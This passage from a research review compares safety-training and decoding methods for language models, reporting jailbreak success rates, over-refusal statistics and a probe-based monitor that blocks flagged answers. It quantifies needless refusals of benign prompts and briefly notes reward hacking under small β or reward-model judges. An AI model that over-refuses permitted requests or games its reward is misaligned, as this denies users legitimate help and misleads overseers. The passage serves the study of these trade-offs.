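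This is some evidence that larger models lose less when made safer, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend. The smallest model also needlessly refused almost half of the safe prompts before any safety method was applied. And the same training may change a larger model less, which would make both its benefits and its side effects smaller. In a separate experiment with 1,500 general safety pairs, DPO cut the pressure attack's success rate from 37.3% to 7.1% in Llama but only from 38.7% to 32.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on 787 pairs about cybercrime did not make it safer even on cybercrime.

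*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Vennemeyer and colleagues in which training methods shifted the balance between safety and usefulness by amounts that depended systematically on model size. This also suggests that size has an effect, but it does not settle the direction of that effect for every method.

### How much data, and which pairs?

The main comparison uses the 5,406 of PKU-SafeRLHF's 63,094 training pairs in which one answer is safe and the other is unsafe. Guan and colleagues varied the number and type of pairs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured how often the pressure attack succeeded. Without any safety method, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time.

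| Pairs | DPO, original data | DPO, filtered data | Flow steering, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| All | 9.9% | 0.3% | 25.6% |

DPO kept improving with more data, and it did better with the filtered pairs than with almost twelve times as many unfiltered ones. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar answers can do harm. Flow steering gained most of its benefit from the first 200 filtered pairs and then stopped improving. The two fixed-vector methods stayed between 34% and 36% regardless of the amount of data.

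Guan and colleagues conclude that flow steering can compete when good data are scarce. The training schedule may explain part of this advantage. DPO made two passes over the data in batches of 256, so 200 pairs gave it only about two weight updates. Flow steering made ten passes in batches of at most eight, for at least 250 updates. A DPO run with smaller batches or more passes might have learned more from the same 200 pairs, though the warning in *QA-LIGN* about small batches would then apply.

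The choice of pairs also affects over-refusal after DPO, even with the same model and source of data. In the 1.5-billion model, DPO on all the original pairs lowered over-refusal from 47.6% to 40.4%, while the role-play attack succeeded 18.5% of the time. The filtered pairs cut that attack's success rate to 1.3% but raised over-refusal to 69.2%. In Llama, by contrast, the filtered pairs made the model safer without increasing over-refusal, which was 8.8% compared with 9.2% for the original pairs.

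### Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards

Companies often fine-tune a chat model again for their own purposes. To imitate this, Guan and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, none chosen for safety. They did not repeat DPO afterwards, and they reused the steering directions from before the update.

| Method | Role-play attack succeeds (before / after) | Pressure attack succeeds (before / after) | Over-refusal (before / after) |
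|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% / 73.5% | 28.8% / 39.4% | 20.5% / 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% / 43.6% | 1.7% / 14.9% | 27.7% / 17.5% |
| Flow steering | 30.8% / 60.2% | 19.8% / 35.8% | 28.1% / 30.8% |

DPO lost much of its protection against the role-play attack after the update, but the DPO models were still considerably safer than unprotected models given the same update. By then, DPO's drawbacks had almost disappeared. Over-refusal rates and MMLU scores were within 1 point of the unprotected models', and HumanEval scores were identical. GSM8K scores fell by 10 points with DPO and 8.5 points without it, so most of that loss comes from the new training data.

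Success rates again varied widely between models. After the update, the role-play attack succeeded 2.9% of the time against the DPO version of Llama and 86.9% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter DPO model, so the largest model was the least robust. Without any attack, the models gave harmful answers to only 3.6% of requests on average.

Flow steering's average GSM8K score hardly changed after the update, but that average may be unreliable. The steered 1.5-billion-parameter model had exactly the same scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval before and after the update, while the other four versions of that model lost 18 to 26 points on GSM8K. A mistake in recording or running the tests seems more likely than perfect stability. How well flow steering's safety lasted depended on the layer. At layer 8 of Llama, it initially held the role-play attack's success rate to 7.7%, half the rate at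 layer 16. After the update, the rate was 71.2% at layer 8 and 9.9% at layer 16.

### Blocking the answers that a probe flags

A probe can watch for harmful answers without steering anything. Guan and colleagues used one that gives each token's internal state h a danger score, averages the scores over every window of 16 tokens, and keeps the highest average:

score = max_i (1/16) · Σ_{t=i}^{i+15} (w · h_t + b)

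The weights w and the constant b come from training on 20,000 labelled answers. Averaging over a window keeps one alarming word from triggering the probe, and taking the maximum keeps a long harmless passage from hiding a short harmful one. If a finished answer's score exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

On the 14-billion-parameter DPO model after ordinary fine-tuning, blocking cut the average success of the two attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%. Over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%, meaning the model refused four more of the 250 safe prompts. Asking the model to rewrite a flagged answer safely also gave 4.2% attack success, with over-refusal at 12.0%. Strengthening flow steering after an alarm was unreliable and at some thresholds made attacks more successful.

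Unlike DPO or steering, blocking leaves answers that pass the check unchanged, so they lose no fluency or accuracy, but it discards wrongly flagged answers entirely. The program also has to wait until an answer is complete before checking it.

In this experiment, Guan and colleagues fed each finished conversation through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probe to that model's states, rather than to those of the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. Probing the model that writes the answer would add only about 4.5 million operations per conversation, compared with 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard, a separate 4-billion-parameter safety classifier that reads the text. When they tested this arrangement on the 32-billion-parameter model's own answers under attack, the probe caught 96.2% of the harmful answers but flagged 12.2% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% of the harmful answers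 and flagged 5.6% of the safe ones.

Access to internal states therefore saves computation but is not essential for blocking attacks. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DPO model, the probe and Qwen3Guard each cut the role-play attack's success rate from 18.5% to 2.2% without raising over-refusal. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the probe might do better.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering in AxBench

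Guan and colleagues did not test system prompts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models of the same two sizes that Yang, Jiang and colleagues used. The task was also of the same kind: working a given concept into the answer. The fine-tuning was ordinary supervised training on answers that contain the concept. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each of 500 concepts.

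A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the user's request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 gets an overall score of 1.0, below the ordinary average of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into broken sentences. The table averages the results over two layers in each model.

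| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The prompt tied with the best trained method in the small model and was far ahead in the larger one. It did this well even though *AxBench* tuned each steering method for every concept, choosing among 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scoring the method on the other half. Larger models tend to follow written instructions better, which would explain why only prompting improved so much. If the same is true of safety instructions, system prompts should compare better with steering as models grow, but *AxBench* tested only two model sizes and no harmful requests.

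Stronger steering made the answers less relevant for every method. In the earlier layers, it raised the concept score only up to a point, beyond which that score fell too.

Some of the rankings below the top depend on the set-up. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal states into thousands of separate features, any of which can serve as a steering direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and label the features, which brought the method close to LoRA on the same benchmark. SSV, the trained fixed vector, came last in *AxBench* with an average of 0.03 but had a much stronger effect in Yang, Jiang and colleagues' comparison. The two studies score the methods differently, but a gap this wide suggests that how researchers train and scale a vector can matter more than the type of method.

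### Correcting answers after they are written

Another option is to let the model answer freely and have a second model correct its answers. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM compared five such correctors in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025). Three were "aligners", models trained to rewrite harmful answers, and two were ordinary chat models instructed to do the same. They corrected answers from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

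The researchers also tested whether each system could recognise a harmful answer. Four worked examples in the prompt barely helped the base models, changing their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of labelled answers, by −2 to +0.2 points. The chat versions of Llama and Granite were 10 to 13 points more accurate than their base versions, while Mistral's chat version was 4 points less accurate because it missed three quarters of the harmful answers. The chat versions also had different prompts, so training does not account for the whole difference.

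For users with benign prompts, false alarms matter most. The reported precision and recall on answers to XSTest prompts imply that the Granite aligner flagged about 2% of harmless answers. The w2s-aligner substantially rewrote 22% of them, and the ethical-aligner rewrote almost all of them, though a rewritten answer is not necessarily worse.

Two panels then compared the corrected answers with the originals. A panel of chat models chose the harmless answer, and a panel of reward models scored general quality. The table shows how often each panel preferred the correction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

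| Corrector | Chat-model panel | Reward-model panel |
|---|---|---|
| Granite aligner | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama with an instruction | 95.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral with an instruction | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| w2s-aligner | 89.0% | 79.4% |
| ethical-aligner | 33.2% | 16.7% |

Llama came second with one panel and fourth with the other, on the same answers. The judges within each panel also agreed only weakly, with agreement of 0.28 among the chat models and 0.43 among the reward models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Granite aligner leads partly because it changes only the answers it has flagged as harmful, which are the easiest to improve. It was also the fastest, taking 11 to 14 seconds for 16 answers compared with 18 to 27 for the others, but it is smaller, with 2 billion parameters rather than 7 or 8 billion.

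The framework covers detection, answer quality, computation and resistance to attack. It does not cover accuracy on ordinary tasks, so it can't be used to measure how correction affects arithmetic or programming.

### The comparison that is missing

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that applies DPO, a system prompt and logit guidance to one model and measures perplexity on benign prompts. *EnchTable* (2025) comes closest. It reports results for DPO, a fixed safety instruction and a decoding method that restricts token choice, measuring unsafe answers and performance on tasks such as coding.

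On the coding task, the instruction left 27.7% of answers to harmful requests unsafe, while the decoding method left 49.7%. The task score was 0.433 with the instruction and 0.531 with the decoding method, and *EnchTable* describes both as a notable loss. The instruction made answers safer but lowered the task score more, so these figures do not show which method has the better trade-off.

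## Can the methods be combined so that the cost falls?

The methods act at different points, so a developer can use several on one model. Guan and colleagues used a probe to block flagged answers from a DPO model, which added few needless refusals. Combining methods reduces the loss of fluency and capability if one method corrects an error that the other makes. If both make the model more likely to refuse benign prompts, the combined loss can exceed the sum of their separate losses.

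Suppose a model refuses a benign prompt 2% of the time, and DPO and a system prompt each add 2 to the logit of refusing. Either one alone raises the refusal rate to 13%, but together they raise it to 53%. Real effects may not add up exactly, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a safety prompt added the most needless refusals in the two models that already had extensive safety training.

### Subtracting the bias that safety training leaves

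In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) examined why stronger safety training makes a model less helpful. They applied DPO twice to a copy of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, first using pairs ranked by helpfulness and then pairs ranked by safety. A smaller β in the safety stage made the model safer but often less helpful, and a small β with long training sometimes corrupted its text. Many needless refusals began with words such as "Unfortunately".

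To find out whether the model favoured such words regardless of the request, they gave it nonsense. They built 500 prompts of 10 to 40 random tokens, each followed by 19 random tokens in place of an answer, and ran them through the model from before the safety stage and the one from after it. The bias at position i of the answer is the average difference between the two models' logits:

b_i = (1/500) · Σ (z_after − z_before)

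Safety training raised the logits of refusing words much more than those of other tokens even on random strings, which it should barely affect, and a smaller β made the bias larger. This fits the DPO loss, which does not constrain the model on prompts outside the training data. Removing almost 2,000 training examples that began with refusing words left a similar bias, so the model had not simply copied those openings.

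Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference (TSDI) corrects for the bias by subtracting its measured value, b_i, from the logits at each of the first 20 tokens of an answer. Suppose an answer can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the logit of "Sorry" is 3 lower before safety training. Safety training raises that logit by 2 on harmless prompts and by 8 on harmful ones, and the measured bias is 2.

| | Refusals of a harmless prompt | Refusals of a harmful prompt |
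|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 5% |
| After safety training | 27% | 99% |
| With the bias subtracted | 5% | 95% |

In this example, the correction lowers the refusal logit by 2 on both prompts. This moves the refusal threshold without making the model better at telling the prompts apart. It works because the harmful prompt was so far past the threshold that the correction barely changes its chance of being refused.

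Tran and colleagues tested safety on 4,488 harmful requests, with an automatic judge scoring the responses. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4 compare the tested model's answers to ordinary AlpacaEval instructions with those of the starting model, which had been through neither DPO stage. With a β of 0.025 in the safety stage, TSDI raised the win rate from 59% to 67%, and safety stayed high. The table compares the corrected model with two earlier models built from the same starting model: SACPO, which also uses two DPO stages, and Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

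| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Safe answers, adult content | Safe answers, security threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 29.9% | 29.4% |
| SACPO | 68.2% | 55.9% | 88.2% |
| Safe RLHF, version 2 | 40.3% | 77.9% | 97.4% |
| DPO with TSDI | 67.1% | 76.5% | 97.4% |

The corrected model is almost as helpful as SACPO and about as safe as this version of Safe RLHF. But the 67% includes whatever the helpfulness stage contributed, so it doesn't show how much of the loss from the safety stage remains. Tran and colleagues judged helpfulness and counted refusal phrases on benign prompts, so the effect on perplexity and on accuracy in capability tests remains open.

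TSDI always reduced refusal phrases but improved the win rate less, especially in models that were very unhelpful to begin with. Some answers lost their opening apology but stayed unhelpful, so the choice of first words doesn't account for all of the damage.

The extra computation is negligible. The developer runs the random prompts through both models once, and during generation the program only subtracts a stored list of numbers from the logits of 20 tokens. The method requires access to the logits and to the model from before the safety stage. The random prompts must not resemble the safety data, or the subtraction would remove the intended refusals.

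Tran and colleagues also tried placing a safety instruction around the user's message. This made the models safer but did not improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. That result would be expected if the instruction mainly makes the models more likely to refuse, as training had already done.

### Adjusting β after training

Developers normally choose β by training several models and comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, train one model and adjust the strength of its training afterwards. At each token, their program runs both the tuned model and the reference model and samples from

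new logits = z_ref + α(z_tuned − z_ref)

An α of 0 gives the reference model, and an α of 1 gives the tuned model. Values in between weaken the effect of training, and values above 1 amplify it. This method is the DExperts rule with the tuned model as the expert and the reference model as both the base and the anti-expert.

The justification comes from the ideal solution π∗. For a model trained to the optimum with a given β,

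π_tuned(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Raising this ratio to the power α changes the exponent to α · r(x,y)/β. Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. Multiplying by π_ref(y|x) then gives the ideal solution for a penalty of β/α. In the Python example, training with β = 0.1 raised needless refusals to 29%. Mixing with α = 0.5 would lower them to 8.4%, the rate for β = 0.2, and α = 2 would raise them to 89%, the rate for β = 0.05.

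This is exact for complete answers, but the program mixes logits one token at a time. Suppose the reference model opens with A or B equally often. The reward after B is always zero. After A, training triples the weight of the good half of the continuations and cuts the weight of the bad half to a third. The ideal tuned model then opens with A 62.5% of the time. Retraining with half the β would raise this to 82%, but mixing with α = 2 gives only 74%, because the logit of A reflects only the average over its continuations, while a smaller β favours an opening with a few excellent ones.

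In practice the approximation was close. Liu, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1 to train T5-Large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They then retrained it at values between 0.2 and 0.01 and compared each result with the corresponding mixture. On 1,000 posts, a judge model preferred the mixtures to the reference model about as often as it preferred the retrained models to it, even at an α of 10. The mixtures also matched the retrained models in a simpler task that rewarded only the length of a summary. In that task the summaries got worse as the reward rose, so a mixture should be expected to reproduce the reward hacking of a small β along with its benefits.

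The evidence on safety is mostly individual examples. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference version of Zephyr-7B gave steps, and the DPO version advised against it. At α = 10, the model still warned the user, but its words ran together. In another task, PaLM 2 was asked to rewrite a list of arguments without adding anything. A moderate α reduced invented content, but an α of 5 made the model copy the arguments word for word and insert stray fragments. Liu, Guo and colleagues assessed ordinary answers using judged summaries and MT-Bench conversations, which provide little evidence about over-refusal.

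Mixing requires both models and doubles the time and memory needed for generation. A developer can avoid this by using the mixture only to find a good α, then retraining once at β/α. Averaging the two models' weights also avoids running both models, but it performed worse.

An α below 1 can reduce over-refusal, but it also weakens refusals of harmful requests. Unlike TSDI, the method cannot separate a bias from the intended effect, because α multiplies both.

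### Amplifying what DPO changed

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, take the same difference to its limit. At each step, their program first keeps every token whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the top token's. Among these it picks the token with the largest value of

log p_DPO(token) − log p_ref(token)

As α grows without limit, the mixture of logits makes the same choice if it considers only the same tokens. The reference model then affects the choice only through the initial filter. Berdoz and colleagues argue that this is an advantage because even an ideally trained model can favour a worse answer if the reference model strongly favoured it.

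They applied DPO to Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on six preference datasets. Reward models for the same datasets scored the method's responses higher than those from ordinary decoding, which always picked the DPO model's most likely token, in 60 to 99% of comparisons. The gains were smallest on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The choice of judge can change the result. For the smallest Qwen model trained on the Nectar dataset, the method's answers won 84% of comparisons judged by the reward model but only 44% of those judged by GPT-4. This looks like reward hacking, although the larger models did well with both judges. With OLMo-2, an independently trained open model, the method beat ordinary decoding in 71.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion.

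Human raters preferred it in 58.7% of comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. If the 502 judgements were spread evenly over the four rival methods, the margin of error is about 9 points, so even this advantage is barely distinguishable from chance.

All of these tests measure preference, and a preferred answer can still contain a wrong digit or a needless refusal. Suppose the reference model gives the right digit in a sum a probability of 86% and a wrong one 8%, while the DPO model gives them 85% and 9%. The wrong digit passes the filter, and the program always writes it because its probability has risen while the right digit's has fallen, even though the right digit is still far more probable in both models. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can override an obvious continuation. In experiments with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, they applied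 the correction only where the next token was uncertain, and this prevented much of the damage.

Over-refusal could also increase. TSDI subtracts the average difference between the two models because that difference favours words of refusal on any prompt. Alignment-Aware Decoding selects for the largest difference, so it could make occasional apologies regular in a model with the bias that Tran and colleagues found. Subtracting the bias before comparing the models might help, but this is untested.

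The method roughly halves generation speed on one graphics processor, or reduces it to about three quarters of normal if two processors run the models in parallel. It also needs the exact reference model from before DPO. Results were mixed on models trained by reinforcement learning, and on one dataset the average reward fell from 7.2 with ordinary decoding to 3.0 with the method.

Developers can avoid the slower generation of guided decoding by training the model on the answers it produces. Berdoz and colleagues ran another round of DPO with these as the preferred answers and ordinary samples as the rejected ones. The resulting model started from a tenth of the preference data and nearly matched one trained on all of it. On two other datasets, a second round undid the gains of the first, so repeating the process doesn't reliably help.

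### Training a prompt's effect into the model

A prompt's effect can go into the weights in a similar way. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its prompted probabilities without the prompt. On passages X from a large body of text, with C as the prompt, the training minimises

KL( p_original(X|C) ‖ p_new(X) )

Askell and colleagues' prompt of fourteen conversations probably took up about 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens their models could process at once. Distillation freed this space and removed the need to process the prompt. For both ordinary and toxic sentence openings, it reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did. Workers who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers consider weak evidence of a small loss from distillation.

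The distilled models also kept the prompted models' slight loss on Lambada, so the prompt's length alone can't explain that loss. Distillation copies a prompt's side effects along with its benefits and makes them permanent, so a developer should measure the prompt's over-refusal before distilling.

An October 2026 paper, *DIAL* (2026), removes much of this rigidity. It trains a small adapter beside a frozen language model, and the operator can set how strongly the model follows an instruction. The training target mixes the model's probabilities with and without the instruction:

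p_target ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

This is the formula for adjusting β, with the prompted model in place of the tuned one. Generating from the target directly would take two model passes per token, so the adapter learns to imitate the target in one. During training, the program draws values of α between 0.5 and 2, has the model generate an answer with the adapter on, and reduces the difference from the target at every token. The adapter therefore learns from the kind of text the model will produce in use, whereas Askell and colleagues trained on existing text.

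The adapter is a form of activation steering that varies with the instruction, the text so far and α. At each token it produces a direction u of length one and a threshold τ, and changes the internal state h to

h + max(0, τ − u · h) · u

If u · h is 3 and τ is 5, the state moves 2 units along u. If u · h is already 6, it doesn't move. A further step adjusts the length of the result. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this method doesn't push states that already satisfy the instruction.

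On Gemma-2-9B the adapter has 20.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size, and generation runs at 96 to 99% of normal speed. The adapter needs access to the model's internal states but no labelled answers, and it can apply instructions that were not in its training data. In *DIAL*'s tests, concepts and personas became more pronounced as α rose, and the balance between concept and fluency was competitive. Combining the adapter with a written prompt improved compliance with checkable instructions, such as answering in JSON. *DIAL* lists child safety and investment advice as possible uses, but success with personas is only indirect evidence about harmful requests and needless refusals.

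The training target's text becomes less coherent above α = 2, but excessive refusals of benign prompts could begin at a lower α. If a safety instruction raises refusals of the Python question from 2% to 8%, the target refuses it 27% of the time at α = 2, and an adapter that imitates the target well will do the same. At α = 0.5 the target refuses it only 4% of the time, but the model will also follow the instruction less closely on harmful requests.
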